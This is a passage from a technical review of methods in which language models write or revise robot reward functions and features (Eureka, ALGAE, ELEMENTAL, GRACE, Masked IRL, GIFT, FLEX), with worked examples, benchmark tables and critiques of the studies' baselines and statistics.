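In most of these comparisons, "human" means the reward that came with the benchmark. An expert wrote it, but 89% of the reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners surveyed by Booth and colleagues described their own rewards as suboptimal. The expert may also have cared about things the task score ignores, such as smooth movement. Eureka, by contrast, chose its reward from hundreds of candidates using the same task score used in the comparison.

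The later studies make it possible to check how much the baseline matters. Both Gao and colleagues and Liu and colleagues report a human-normalised score:

(method − sparse) / (human − sparse)

"Sparse" is the result of training directly on the task score, and "human" is the result of training with the expert's reward, so a score of 1 matches the expert. On the cabinet task, the expert's reward gave a success rate of only 0.11, compared with 0.04 for sparse. Because the difference is only 0.07, every 7 percentage points of success above sparse add 1 to the score, and RF-Agent's success rate of 0.79 gives a score of 10.7.

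The last column below recalculates each average from the published results without that one task:

| Language model | Method | All seven tasks | Without the cabinet task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Eureka | 2.00 | 1.19 |
| GPT-4o | REvolve, automatic version | 2.03 | 1.11 |
| GPT-4o | RF-Agent | 2.68 | 1.34 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Eureka | 2.14 | 1.64 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | RF-Agent | 2.63 | 1.49 |
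| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | MLREF | 3.29 | 1.56 |

With GPT-4o, the average falls from at least twice the expert's level to between 11% and 34% above it. Most of what remains comes from another task, in which a robot hand turns an object. Without that task too, Eureka scores 1.04, REvolve 0.92 and RF-Agent 1.18, which is close to parity with the experts. (Gao and colleagues also give REvolve an average of 0.67 with the smaller GPT-4o-mini, but their results for the individual tasks work out at about 1.06.)

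The cabinet task also accounts for MLREF's reported lead of 25.2% on these seven tasks. Without it, Eureka is slightly ahead, though the differences are too small to rank the methods confidently. Liu and colleagues also tested 10 tasks with two robot hands, where MLREF had the best average by 6.6%. But over all 17 tasks, Eureka had the best mean result on eight, MLREF on six and RF-Agent on three. More elaborate search has therefore brought less progress over three years than the averages suggest.

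The lower rows of the table may still overstate the language models' advantage. Liu and colleagues reused Gao and colleagues' human and sparse results instead of retraining those policies. On the four-legged running task, Eureka scored 12.35 in their experiments and 5.77 in Gao and colleagues'. The newer language model can't explain all of the difference, because MLREF reached 10.77 with GPT-4o. Different training settings probably explain much of it, in which case the expert's reward might also have scored higher under the new settings.

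Gao and colleagues provide more direct evidence by dividing 10 two-handed tasks according to how well the expert's reward worked. All the language-model methods did well on the tasks where it worked badly. On the other tasks, Eureka and REvolve failed to reach half the performance of the expert's reward in three cases: placing an object, opening a bottle and stacking blocks. RF-Agent matched the expert's reward or did slightly better. These tests used GPT-4o-mini, and a stronger model might have narrowed the gap. Still, the results suggest that when a language model's reward is reported as better than a human's, the human's reward often hardly worked.

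Ma and colleagues also tried starting Eureka from the expert's reward instead of from scratch. On every task they selected for this test, this worked better than both the expert's reward and ordinary Eureka. They suggest that people usually know which variables matter but are worse at turning them into a reward. If so, the language model may contribute mainly by adjusting the shapes and weights of reward terms, using features a person could have listed.

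### Memorised rewards and newer models

A language model might do well on a benchmark because it has seen the expert's reward in its training data. Ma and colleagues consider this unlikely for Eureka, since both benchmarks came out around or after GPT-4's September 2021 knowledge cutoff. Most of Eureka's rewards also correlated only weakly with the experts' rewards. The argument from release dates is weaker for Text2Reward, because one of its benchmarks, Meta-World, dates from 2020.

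The argument no longer applies to newer results on Eureka's tasks. Those benchmarks have been public for years, and Ma and colleagues committed to releasing their prompts and generated rewards. The training data of a newer model could therefore include both the experts' rewards and Eureka's. New tasks are better evidence. Xie and colleagues had GPT-4 write rewards for six movements that had no expert reward, including a backflip by a one-legged robot. The trained robots succeeded in 94% to 100% of attempts, though Xie and colleagues judged success themselves from videos. Ma and colleagues used Eureka to teach a simulated hand to spin a pen, after training it to turn the pen to arbitrary orientations.

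The re-runs of Eureka described above all come from researchers presenting a rival method, and each group found its own method best on average. The original study is also becoming harder to repeat exactly. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) had to use a newer version of Eureka because NVIDIA no longer supports the simulator it used originally.

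The choice of language model may matter more than the choice of search method. When Liu and colleagues replaced DeepSeek-V4-Flash with the older GPT-4o, MLREF's performance on three tasks fell to 41% of its previous level on average. Removing the store of modules, the method's main idea, reduced it to 73%. These averages are rough because they cover only three tasks, and the drop with GPT-4o came mostly from the two manipulation tasks.

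The most recent model in these comparisons, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, is from 2026 but is not among the strongest. The 2025 study used the small gpt-4.1-nano. *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (2026) tested four frontier models on robot tasks, but the models chose the robot's actions directly and wrote no rewards. We therefore don't know how often the strongest current models would still get a sign wrong or guess at a missing variable.

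## Language models that propose features while data sets the weights

The reward program in the previous section contains guesses about both the features that matter, such as the cup's distance from the laptop, and their weights, such as −4. Several methods use the language model only to propose features, as code that returns feature values without weights. Demonstrations or rankings then determine the weights, often through maximum-entropy IRL.

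### ALGAE adds one feature at a time

Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, presented ALGAE, which starts from an incomplete feature set and repeats these steps:

1. Fit the weights of the current features to the demonstrations with maximum-entropy IRL.
2. Plan the best trajectory under the resulting reward.
3. Compare this trajectory with the demonstration, and stop if they are close enough.
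4. Otherwise, give a language model both trajectories, a description of the task and the scene, and the names of the features already in the set. Ask for one new feature that explains why the demonstration was better.
5. Ask the model for code that computes the feature, add it to the set, and return to step 1.

In the cup example, suppose the robot measures only path length, and the person always demonstrates path B. With paths A, B and C available, the best fit is a penalty of 0.91 per metre, so the robot plans path A, the shortest. The language model then receives path A, path B and the position of the laptop. It would probably propose the cup's distance from the laptop, because path A passes within 5 centimetres of it. Adding that feature and refitting the weights makes path B the best path, so the loop stops.

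Peng and colleagues show the model a trajectory instead of the weights because they expect a trajectory to be easier to interpret. On their simulated robot arm, each trajectory still had 21 steps of 97 numbers, so a pair contained over 4,000 numbers. But the prompt narrowed the search considerably by listing only a person, a laptop and a tabletop, describing the cup as fragile and at risk of slipping, and asking for something computable from the robot's position relative to objects.

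### How well ALGAE recovered missing features

Peng and colleagues tested ALGAE with GPT-4o in three small grid worlds and on a simulated JACO arm carrying a coffee cup. Each of the main tests left out one feature. After learning, they moved either the goal or the relevant object and measured the normalised reward of the robot's new plan. These are the arm's scores with a new goal:

| Method | Laptop distance | Height above table | Cup orientation | Distance from person |
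|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALGAE | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Model proposes all features in one go | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Model also sets the weights | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Reward learned from the raw state | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Random trajectory | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.38 |

The reward learned from the raw state was about as good as picking a trajectory at random. ALGAE's lead was clearest for the laptop. It scored 0.93 there when the laptop moved, so GPT-4o had evidently found a feature tied to the laptop rather than to a spot on the desk. In the grid worlds, ALGAE scored at least 0.99, compared with 0.72 to 0.90 for the two methods that prompted for everything at once.

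The sample was small, with three random seeds and five test scenes. For height above the table, standard errors of 0.12 and 0.16 make it hard to distinguish ALGAE's 0.68 from the lower score of 0.51. Peng and colleagues describe ALGAE as better on every feature, but for distance from the person it only tied with the method in which the model also set the weights, with both scoring 0.53 when the person moved.

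The second and third rows show that fitting weights to data isn't enough by itself. When GPT-4o proposed all the features at once, fitted weights did worse for the laptop than weights GPT-4o supplied. Peng and colleagues found many irrelevant features in these sets. A few demonstrations can't rule them all out, as with the bowl that always stood next to the laptop. ALGAE's advantage therefore seems to come largely from adding a feature only after the current set has failed to reproduce the demonstration.

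In further tests with two missing features, such as laptop distance and cup orientation, ALGAE's reward improved with each iteration.

Peng and colleagues also tried ALGAE on Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm. A person operated the robot remotely to give three demonstrations of each of three tasks: approaching a watering can, holding it at the right height above a plant pot, and carrying a wet rag without passing over a textbook. The researchers then moved the can or the book, or changed the height of the pot. ALGAE scored higher than the method in which the language model also set the weights, and by a wider margin than in simulation. In the cluttered room, that method had included the robot's position relative to every object. The researchers restricted the robot's test poses to safe zones, so the results give little evidence of how badly the robot could have behaved with an incorrect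 reward.

### Deciding when the feature set is complete

The main weakness of these experiments is in step 3, where Peng and colleagues used the ground-truth features to decide whether the planned trajectory matched the demonstration. Those are the features ALGAE is meant to find, so a deployed robot wouldn't have them.

Comparing only the features in the current set would miss any difference that none of them measures, such as a tipped cup. Comparing raw states would count even a harmless change in the elbow's position as a mismatch. Peng and colleagues suggest that, ideally, a person would watch the robot and judge. They did not test this, and it would make the loop less automatic.

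A wrong feature can pass even a perfect comparison of behaviour. In the cup example, suppose the model had proposed the cup's y-coordinate, which measures how far back on the desk it is. With weights of −1 on length and 1.2 on the y-coordinate summed over the waypoints, paths A, B and C score −0.42, −0.31 and −0.44. The robot takes path B, as demonstrated, and the loop stops. If someone later moves the laptop to (0, 0.35), the robot will carry the coffee over it. Because these demonstrations fit both features, ALGAE relies on the language model to propose the laptop instead of the coordinate.

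### ELEMENTAL shows the model pictures

In *ELEMENTAL*, Chen, Moorman and Gombolay (2025) argue that long lists of states convey complex movements poorly. They gave a vision-language model images of the demonstration, a description of the task and the environment's code. For walking and running, they overlaid several moments of the movement in a single image. For manipulation, robotics experts picked four frames instead, because overlaid arms would be hard to tell apart. The model returned a Python function that computes the features.

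Chen and colleagues also criticise ALGAE for tailoring its prompts to each setting and for testing only short tasks. ALGAE's trajectories had five steps on Spot, nine in the grid worlds and 21 on the arm, not fewer than five as they claim. Their own tasks are still much longer, with 1,000 steps in a demonstration of a running humanoid.

With tasks this long, ELEMENTAL can't consider every possible trajectory when it fits the weights, so it trains a policy on the current reward and compares the policy's feature totals with those of the demonstrations. The differences determine which weights it raises and lowers, as in ordinary maximum-entropy IRL. ELEMENTAL rescales these differences so that their absolute values sum to 1, adds them to the weights, and rescales the weights in the same way. For example, with weights of 0.5 and 0.5 and differences of 0.3 and −0.1, the rescaled differences are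 0.75 and −0.25. Adding them gives 1.25 and 0.25, which are rescaled to 0.83 and 0.17.

This keeps training stable, but differences of 0.003 and −0.001 would produce the same change. There are only five steps, and they don't shrink as the robot's behaviour approaches the demonstration. The final weights can therefore depend heavily on the last comparison, so they are a rough guide to how much each feature matters to the demonstrator.

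After fitting the weights, ELEMENTAL sends them to the vision-language model, along with each feature's average value in the demonstrations and under the policy. The model can then rescale, rewrite, add or discard features. Chen and colleagues allowed three rounds of this in their main experiments.

### What ELEMENTAL's results support

Chen and colleagues tested ELEMENTAL with GPT-4o on nine simulated tasks, using five demonstrations per task from trained policies rather than people. Their main result is an average improvement of 42.3% over Eureka. To calculate it, they compared the best of three runs for each method and counted the Shadow hand task as a 100% improvement because Eureka never produced a working program for it. Without that task, the average is 35%.

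The averages over five runs are more informative:

| Task | Eureka | ELEMENTAL | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 192.66 | 258.50 | 0.009 |
| Balancing a ball | 412.16 | 438.90 | 0.201 |
| Flying a quadcopter | −0.27 | −0.44 | 0.970 |
| Opening a cabinet | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.265 |
| Running, four-legged "ant" | 4.09 | 7.00 | 0.015 |
| Running, humanoid | 3.69 | 4.70 | 0.002 |
| Walking, ANYmal robot | −2.14 | −0.37 | 0.021 |
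| Turning an object, Allegro hand | 2.36 | 20.54 | 0.004 |
| Turning an object, Shadow hand | 0.00 | 1.57 | 0.004 |

ELEMENTAL had a better average score than Eureka on eight tasks, and the difference was statistically significant on six. It took longer, averaging 168 minutes per task to Eureka's 68. Inverse reinforcement learning without the language model's features failed on most tasks. Its best runs scored 0.88 on the ant and 0.01 on the Allegro hand (higher is better).

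The study also supports the idea that language models are better at writing features than whole rewards. About 80% of ELEMENTAL's first programs ran, compared with less than half of Eureka's, partly because a feature function is a simpler program to write.

The evidence that pictures help is weaker. In one test, Chen and colleagues replaced the demonstration images with images of random behaviour, such as a falling humanoid, but still fitted the weights to good demonstrations. ELEMENTAL did better with these misleading pictures than with no pictures on six of the nine tasks, and on pole balancing it did better with them than with the correct pictures. Since each score is the best of three runs, chance probably explains many of these differences.

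To check whether GPT-4o was recalling published rewards, the researchers changed the ant task by reversing the order of the state variables, weakening gravity, or asking the ant to run backwards. ELEMENTAL had a higher average than Eureka on all three versions, but the difference was significant only for running backwards. The researchers attribute Eureka's lower scores on the changed tasks to memorised rewards. But when the variables were reversed, Eureka's average fell by 1.5 and ELEMENTAL's by 1.3, so that change doesn't distinguish the two methods.

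Chen and colleagues also asked 12 people to teach a real JACO arm three skills for mixing a salad, using both ELEMENTAL and Eureka. For each skill, people guided the arm by hand, described what they wanted and gave feedback after watching the robot. Each round of learning took less than four minutes. Participants rated the results without knowing which system had produced them. On scales from 4 to 28, ELEMENTAL averaged 20.6 for performing the task and 19.8 for matching the person's strategy, compared with 12.4 and 10.5 for Eureka (both p < 0.001). Eureka's rewards used only the person's words, so this is good evidence that a demonstration adds useful information, but it doesn't isolate the benefit of fitting weights with IRL.

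### Rankings from the language model itself

Weights can come from rankings as well as demonstrations. In *Learning Reward for Robot Skills Using Large Language Models via Self-Alignment*, Zeng, Mu and Shao (2024) have the language model rank the robot's attempts, because they argue it is better at comparing outcomes than at choosing numbers. They give an example from Language to Rewards in which the model set a robot's torso height to 0.3 metres, and its explanation when asked why was that "the specific value here is arbitrary".

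In this method, GPT-4 first divides the task into steps, lists what the robot should and shouldn't do in each, and writes a reward program in which every number is an adjustable parameter. A reinforcement learning algorithm then trains a policy, pausing regularly to collect five attempts by the current policy and five stored earlier attempts, if there are any. The system describes each attempt to GPT-4 using the feature values from the attempt's last step, and GPT-4 ranks the attempts.

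The algorithm also ranks the attempts using the current reward. It takes the pairs on which this ranking and GPT-4's disagree, adds an equal number on which they agree, and looks for reward parameters that make GPT-4's preferences more probable. It keeps the new parameters only if they reduce the disagreement.

Suppose one attempt ends 5 centimetres from the shelf with the cup tilted by 37 degrees, which gives a tilt value of 0.20. Another ends 40 centimetres away with the cup upright. With weights of −1 on both distance in metres and tilt, the last steps of the two attempts score −0.25 and −0.40, so the reward ranks the tilted cup higher. If GPT-4 ranks the upright cup higher, changing the tilt weight to −4 makes the reward match that ranking, because the scores become −0.85 and −0.40.

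When the rankings agree but the robot still fails, the system prompts GPT-4 to suggest which parameters to change. It uses only the suggested direction, up or down, and searches for a value that doesn't create new disagreements.

Zeng and colleagues tested this on six manipulation tasks with five seeds each. The robot picked up a cube about 1% of the time with GPT-4's original reward, but came close to the performance of an expert-written reward after the adjustment. On pushing a chair, the adjustment raised the success rate to 84%, from a baseline the paper gives as 61% in one place and 69% in another. Success with the expert's reward peaked at 35%. Adjusting with only the rankings gave 74%, and with only GPT-4's suggested directions 76%, so the two seem to work best together.

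On three other tasks, the method also did as well as Eureka or better while using far fewer tokens:

| Task | Self-alignment: success | Self-alignment: tokens | Eureka: success | Eureka: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a cabinet | 100% | 15,633 | 100% | 64,698 |
| Pushing a door | 100% | 17,543 | 0% | 1,284,924 |
| Opening scissors | 95% | 130,969 | 0.24% | 1,338,778 |

The comparison put Eureka at a disadvantage because Zeng and colleagues trained each of its policies for only five epochs before asking for a revision. They note that visible progress on these tasks often takes hundreds or thousands of epochs.

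The adjusted weights also change during training, so they don't describe a fixed preference. As a robot learns to pick up a cube, they first emphasise reaching the cube, then grasping it, then carrying it to the goal. They guide learning in stages, and Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that training a new policy with only the final weights may not produce the same performance.

People supply only the task description and the test for success. The rankings can therefore make the reward more consistent with GPT-4's judgements, but they can't show that a user would agree. The rankings also don't reflect how the robot reached its final position. If the cup passes over the laptop on its way to the shelf, the laptop feature is back to zero by the last step, so GPT-4 has no basis for ranking the attempt lower.

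### GRACE uses data to select whole programs

In *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026), the language model writes complete reward programs, constants included, and data decides which programs survive. The model needs no description of the task. It receives examples of expert behaviour and of random behaviour, and tries to write a program that gives the expert's states higher rewards. The score for a program r is

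f(r) = average of log D(s) over expert states + average of log(1 − D(s)) over other states

where D(s) = exp(r(s)) / (exp(r(s)) + π(a|s)), and π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes the recorded action. For example, let π be 0.25 everywhere. A program that gives every state a reward of 0 has D = 0.8 throughout and scores −1.83. A program that gives expert states 1 and other states −3 scores −0.27.

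GRACE keeps a population of 20 programs. In each generation it picks programs to revise, favouring those with higher scores. It sends the model their code, the states they scored wrongly and the rewards they gave those states. Where necessary, GRACE then trains a policy on the best program and adds the policy's behaviour to the negative examples. This can expose loopholes that random behaviour never reached.

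Sapora and colleagues tested GRACE on 20 levels of BabyAI, a grid world with instructions such as "open the door matching the key". They compared it with GAIL, which trains a neural network to distinguish expert behaviour from the agent's. GRACE had eight expert demonstrations per level and GAIL had 2,000. Some of the resulting success rates were:

| Level | Agent trained on the true reward | GRACE | GAIL |
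|---|---|---|---|
| Open two doors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| Open a door in a given location | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Open the door matching the key | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Put two balls in the right rooms | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Several tasks with one reward | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.31 |

GRACE can outperform the true reward, which records only success, because its programs can also reward progress. On some long tasks, a correct program gave the agent too little guidance, so Sapora and colleagues had to ask explicitly for programs that reward progress.

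A reward program can score perfectly and still train an agent poorly, as happened on the matching-door level. The GRACE paper reports that its programs reached perfect accuracy on held-out data on all the BabyAI levels, ranking every expert state above every other state. Yet the agent trained on the matching-door program succeeded less than half as often as one trained on the true reward. The program may have been wrong in states outside the data, as in Tien and colleagues' experiments, or it may have been hard to learn from.

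GRACE was less successful with larger states. On a simulated humanoid, it averaged 5,809 with GPT-4o and 5,921 with another model, while GAIL reached 6,521 with 200 demonstrations. Sapora and colleagues suspect that language models struggle to interpret long arrays of numbers. GRACE made about 2,000 calls to a language model, on average, to recover a reward for one of these simulated bodies.

### Which errors the data can correct

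Fitting the weights to data can reverse the effect that a language model proposed for a feature. In ELEMENTAL's humanoid experiment, GPT-4o added a feature for sideways speed, with the explanation that it would penalise sideways movement. The feature averaged 2.31 for the demonstrator and 2.05 for the trained policy, and its fitted weight was +0.119. The final reward therefore encouraged sideways movement, which matched the demonstrations better.

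A weight can also correct a feature's scale. GPT-4o first divided the humanoid's forward speed by 10, and a weight ten times as large would have cancelled that out. But no weight can change the 30-centimetre radius inside the laptop feature. Zeng and colleagues' method can tune such a constant because it treats every number as a parameter, and GRACE can rewrite it. ALGAE and ELEMENTAL need the language model to propose a new version of the feature.

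Useless features can end up with weights near zero if the demonstrations vary enough. ELEMENTAL prompts the language model to consider discarding features with such weights. Like Eureka's similar advice, this could remove a laptop penalty just because nothing had triggered it.

Errors in a feature's code are harder to correct. In the salad study, one participant wanted the spoon to point downwards before stirring, and ELEMENTAL's feature compared the first three numbers of the hand's orientation with a downward vector. Eureka's program for the same arm stored orientation as four numbers, presumably a quaternion. If ELEMENTAL's did too, the first three numbers don't give the spoon's direction. Fitting can lower the weight on such a feature, but it can't fix the feature's code.

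Better examples can expose some omissions in reward programs. For the two-door level, GRACE often proposed programs that ignored the order in which the agent opened the doors. For the level with two balls, some programs rewarded dropping them anywhere. Sapora and colleagues say that a relevant negative example easily fixes such errors, but someone has to supply it or the agent has to produce it during training.

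The methods differ in how much evidence of a missing feature they give the language model. ALGAE shows it the full trajectories, so it could find a difference in the cup's tilt even if no feature measures tilt. ELEMENTAL's feedback contains only averages of the existing features, and the model receives pictures of the demonstration but none of the robot's own attempt. In Zeng and colleagues' method, GPT-4 ranks attempts from descriptions that include only the features it proposed, so a feature missing from the program is also missing from the descriptions.

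Even with full trajectories, the model has to propose the right feature. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that ALGAE works only when the language model's priors match what the person wants. Suppose the person doesn't mind coffee near the laptop but takes path B because a board near the front of the desk is loose. The model would probably propose laptop distance anyway, and with it the robot would reproduce path B. The mistake would show up only after someone put the laptop away and the robot carried the cup along path A, over the loose board.

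## Language models that revise features from a user's words

The person with the loose board could simply mention it. Path B alone fits a feature for the laptop, a feature for the board and several others, whereas "the board at the front is loose" points to one of them. But that sentence gives no hint of how much extra travel the board is worth. Several recent methods build on this difference: demonstrations show how to act, and words name what matters. In most of them, a language model uses the words to change the robot's features or inputs, and demonstrations then set the weights. (The three main methods below, Masked IRL, GIFT and FLEX, all come from the CLEAR Lab at MIT, which also ran the comparisons with rival methods.)

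### Hiding what the instruction doesn't concern

In *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions*, Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) used an instruction to choose what a robot sees. Their system, LGA, lists the objects in a camera image by name. GPT-4 judges whether each kind of object and each colour matters for the instruction, and LGA blanks out whatever doesn't. A network then learns to copy demonstrated actions from what remains. LGA doesn't learn a reward, but choosing a robot's inputs, like choosing reward features, requires deciding what matters for the task.

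The simulator had 29 kinds of object and 81 colours and textures, and the instructions included fetching "something to drink water out of". Eighteen people picked the relevant items by hand and also corrected GPT-4's selections. Correcting took significantly less time than picking by hand (p < 0.001), and the resulting robots performed about as well.

Blanking out inputs is risky when the instruction doesn't mention something the person cares about. If the instruction is to carry a cup to the shelf, LGA would probably hide the laptop, and then no demonstration could teach the robot to avoid it. *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024) addressed this with PLGA, which looks for pairs of demonstrations that differ even though LGA's selection is the same for both. PLGA gives GPT-4 descriptions of the two scenes, tells it that the person's behaviour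 changed, and asks it to suggest unspoken preferences that would explain the change.

In one test, a person steered a Spot robot straight to a bin when a shirt lay on the floor, but steered it around a drill. The robot later went around a laptop, which had not appeared in any demonstration. In nine simulated scenarios, PLGA tended to succeed more often than LGA, but the difference was statistically significant in only four.

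### Masked IRL

Masked IRL applies the same idea to rewards. Hwang and colleagues tested it on the mug handovers described earlier. The state has 19 numbers: three for the position of the robot's hand, nine for its rotation, three each for the positions of the person and the laptop, and one for the height of the table. A single network takes the state and an encoded instruction and outputs the reward for that instruction.

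For each demonstration, GPT-4o reads the instruction and marks every number in the state as relevant (1) or irrelevant (0). For "Stay away from the laptop", a correct mask keeps the positions of the hand and the laptop. Training then minimises

J = L_IRL + λ · L_mask

L_mask = average over demonstrations of Σₛ Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) · |r(s⁽ʲ⁾) − r(s)|

L_IRL is the usual maximum-entropy loss, mⱼ is the mask's entry for number j, and s⁽ʲ⁾ is the state s with a random amount between 0 and 1 added to number j only. The factor 1 − mⱼ removes the term for relevant numbers, so the loss penalises the network only when an irrelevant number affects the reward. Hwang and colleagues set λ to 10 in simulation and 1 on the real robot.

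Suppose the person happened to stand further to the right whenever the arm stayed clear of the laptop, and the network put a weight of 0.5 on the person's sideways position. The noise shifts that position by 0.5 on average, so the reward changes by 0.25 and each state adds that much to L_mask. If a reward based on the laptop explains the demonstrations equally well, training will move the weight to the laptop, because that removes the penalty.

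### Why a soft mask tolerates mistakes

A simpler method would set every number marked irrelevant to zero before passing the input to the network. If GPT-4o wrongly marked the laptop's position as irrelevant, the network would have no information about where the laptop is and could at best learn a fixed spot on the desk.

With the masking loss, the laptop's position remains in the input. The loss penalizes the network for using the position, but the network can still learn to use it if it helps enough in explaining the demonstrations. All the preferences also share one network, so correct masks for other instructions can partly offset a wrong one. The network needs no mask after training, whereas deletion presumably requires one every time the robot evaluates a reward.

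Hwang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's masks with perfect masks derived from the true preferences. They measured the win rate, or how often the learned reward picks the better of two unseen trajectories. With perfect masks, both deletion and the masking loss beat a network that received the instruction but no mask. With GPT-4o's masks, deletion did poorly, especially with more demonstrations, while the masking loss kept its advantage.

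Masked IRL outperformed earlier language-conditioned methods by up to 15%. To perform comparably, the network without masks needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations, and the network with deletion needed up to 33% more.

Hwang and colleagues suggest that deletion failed because the masks removed useful inputs. But in their measurements for the simplest clear instructions, GPT-4o's masks kept every relevant number in the input, and about 79% of the numbers they kept were relevant. The masks may have been worse for more complicated instructions, or deletion may have failed for some other reason.

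For the real-robot test, two experts guided a Franka arm through 1,200 demonstrations covering 50 preferences. Regret was the gap in true reward between the trajectory that a learned reward ranked highest and the best one available. Compared with the network without masks, Masked IRL reduced regret by 59.4% with perfect masks and by 44.8% with GPT-4o's, so errors in the masks increased regret. But each learned reward only ranked a fixed set of test trajectories, which is an easier test than Tien and colleagues', where robots could search freely for whatever scored highest.

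Even a perfect mask specifies only which inputs the network uses. The network must still learn how to use them, so the mask would not have stopped Tien and colleagues' robot from moving the spoon behind the person's head.

### Instructions that are themselves vague

People often say "Stay away" without saying from what. In these cases, Masked IRL gives GPT-5 the instruction, the demonstration and the shortest path between the demonstration's start and end points. If the demonstration stays farther from a laptop than the shortest path does, GPT-5 can expand the instruction to "Stay away from the laptop".

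Hwang and colleagues tested this on six preferences, each to stay close to or far from the table, the laptop or the person. GPT-5 recovered the intended instruction 76.4% of the time. The F1 score of the resulting masks, which is 1 only if they keep exactly the relevant numbers, rose from 0.67 to 0.78. With instructions that were clear from the start, it was 0.88. On unseen preferences, Masked IRL with the expanded instructions had a win rate 21.4% higher than the network without masks, which used the vague instructions.

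Two choices made this test easier than ordinary use. Only one preference applied at a time, so GPT-5 never had to separate two reasons for a detour. The researchers also queried GPT-5 in five rounds and trained the rewards on the most accurate round, which a deployed robot could not identify.

### Extending a preference to new objects

A reward learned with a laptop on the desk gives the robot no guidance when the desk holds a phone instead. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) treats each new object as a familiar one if both play the same role in what the person wants. In this method, the language model supplies the words instead of the person.

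GPT-4o first compares trajectories that the person prefers with reference trajectories, such as the shortest path. It receives both as lists of named feature values and proposes three possible motives, in order of likelihood. The prompt requires motives about categories, such as keeping liquids away from water-sensitive electronics, instead of motives about a particular cup and laptop. Another query turns the motives into short questions about objects, such as "is this a fruit?". Finally, GPT-4o matches each new object to an object from training or labels it a distractor. The robot scores a new trajectory τ′ with

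R̃(τ′) = R(f(τ′))

where f swaps each object for its match and R is the original reward, which needs no retraining.

In the cup example, suppose a phone now sits at (0, 0) with a wooden bowl beside it. If GPT-4o matches the phone to the laptop and labels the bowl a distractor, the scores are the same as before, −1.60 for path A and −0.85 for path B, so the robot keeps the coffee away from the phone. The robot also applies the laptop's weight and 30-centimetre zone to the phone, whether or not they suit a phone.

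Amin and colleagues tested this on four simulated tasks: carrying a mug, sweeping things away from a spill, packing a backpack and storing things in a drawer. They compared GIFT with matching by appearance, matching by the similarity of written descriptions, and GPT-4o without an inferred motive. On the backpack and drawer tasks, GIFT's win rate was 20% better than that of the next best method, and on the other two it was 7% better. (The abstract describes the tests as covering over 50 unseen objects, but elsewhere the paper gives a total of over 50 objects, divided between training and testing.)

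The backpack task shows why the motive helps. After training with a paintbrush, matching by appearance or description tended to accept a toothbrush and a broomstick and reject modelling clay. The clay belongs with the paintbrush if the motive is "pack art supplies", but should stay behind if the person is setting aside only painting supplies. The objects alone don't show which motive applies. Without a motive, GPT-4o often labelled relevant objects as distractors.

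GIFT also chose the right objects in a test on a real Franka arm, packing the clay as an art supply and storing a phone as a valuable.

A motive can still be too broad or too narrow. Amin and colleagues note that language models vary unpredictably in how general they make it, and that GIFT doesn't hold back when it is uncertain. They do prove a bound on the error that matching introduces:

error ≤ L · Σ (1 − K)

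K is the similarity between a new state and its match, the sum runs over the states of the trajectory, and L limits how quickly the learned reward can change as similarity falls. The error is the difference between the learned reward with and without the match, so a low bound doesn't mean that the reward fits what the person wants. In GIFT, K is only GPT-4o's yes-or-no judgement, so if GPT-4o matches a toothbrush to a paintbrush, the formula gives an error of zero even though the person doesn't want the toothbrush packed.

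### Three edits for one correction

FLEX, the system in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, is the newest of these methods. It has an edit for each of the feature-set faults described at the start: a missing feature, an irrelevant one, and one at the wrong level of generality. The person watches the robot and types a correction. Suppose the feature set contains cup tilt and distance to a bowl, and the person types "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!"

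1. **Add.** GPT-4o checks whether the existing features cover the correction. They don't, so it proposes a feature for the laptop and writes the code.
2. **Generalise.** GPT-4o states the likely purpose of the correction, such as protecting electronics from liquid. It then considers each feature in turn and replaces the laptop feature with one that covers every object marked "electronic".
3. **Mask.** GPT-4o considers once more, in a separate query for each feature, whether the reward needs it. FLEX removes the bowl feature and keeps the other two.

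The order matters because a feature has to exist before FLEX can broaden it, and the last step should evaluate features in their final form. GPT-4o also receives the earlier corrections, which give it a reason to keep a feature that the latest correction doesn't mention. Maximum-entropy IRL then fits the weights to demonstrations.

Generalising depends on lists of properties that someone wrote in advance. In the coffee scene, the laptop's list is "laptop, rectangular, metal, electronic" and the phone's is "phone, lightweight, metal, electronic". The generated code looks up every object with the chosen property, so it would miss a calculator whose list didn't include "electronic".

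The code also averages proximity over the matching objects, as the prompt requires, which can weaken the protection. With the laptop as the only device, path A has a proximity of 0.25 and scores −1.60, so the robot takes path B at −0.85. If there are four more devices in the room, far from both paths, path A's average proximity falls to 0.05 and its score rises to −0.80, so the robot carries the coffee within 5 centimetres of the laptop. Adding up the values or taking the largest would avoid this.

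### Seven kinds of faulty feature set

The researchers built seven grid-world scenarios, each of which needs a different combination of edits. In the kitchen version, the person says "Don't burn yourself on the stove", a kettle is also hot, and a fridge is irrelevant. They compared FLEX with three alternatives. ALGAE only adds features. "Mask only" has GPT-4o list every plausible feature and then remove the irrelevant ones. "Single query" has GPT-4o rewrite the whole feature set at once. The scores are normalised rewards:

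| Edits needed | ALGAE | Mask only | Single query | FLEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Generalise | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Mask | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Add, generalise | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Add, mask | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Mask, generalise | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| All three | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.99 |

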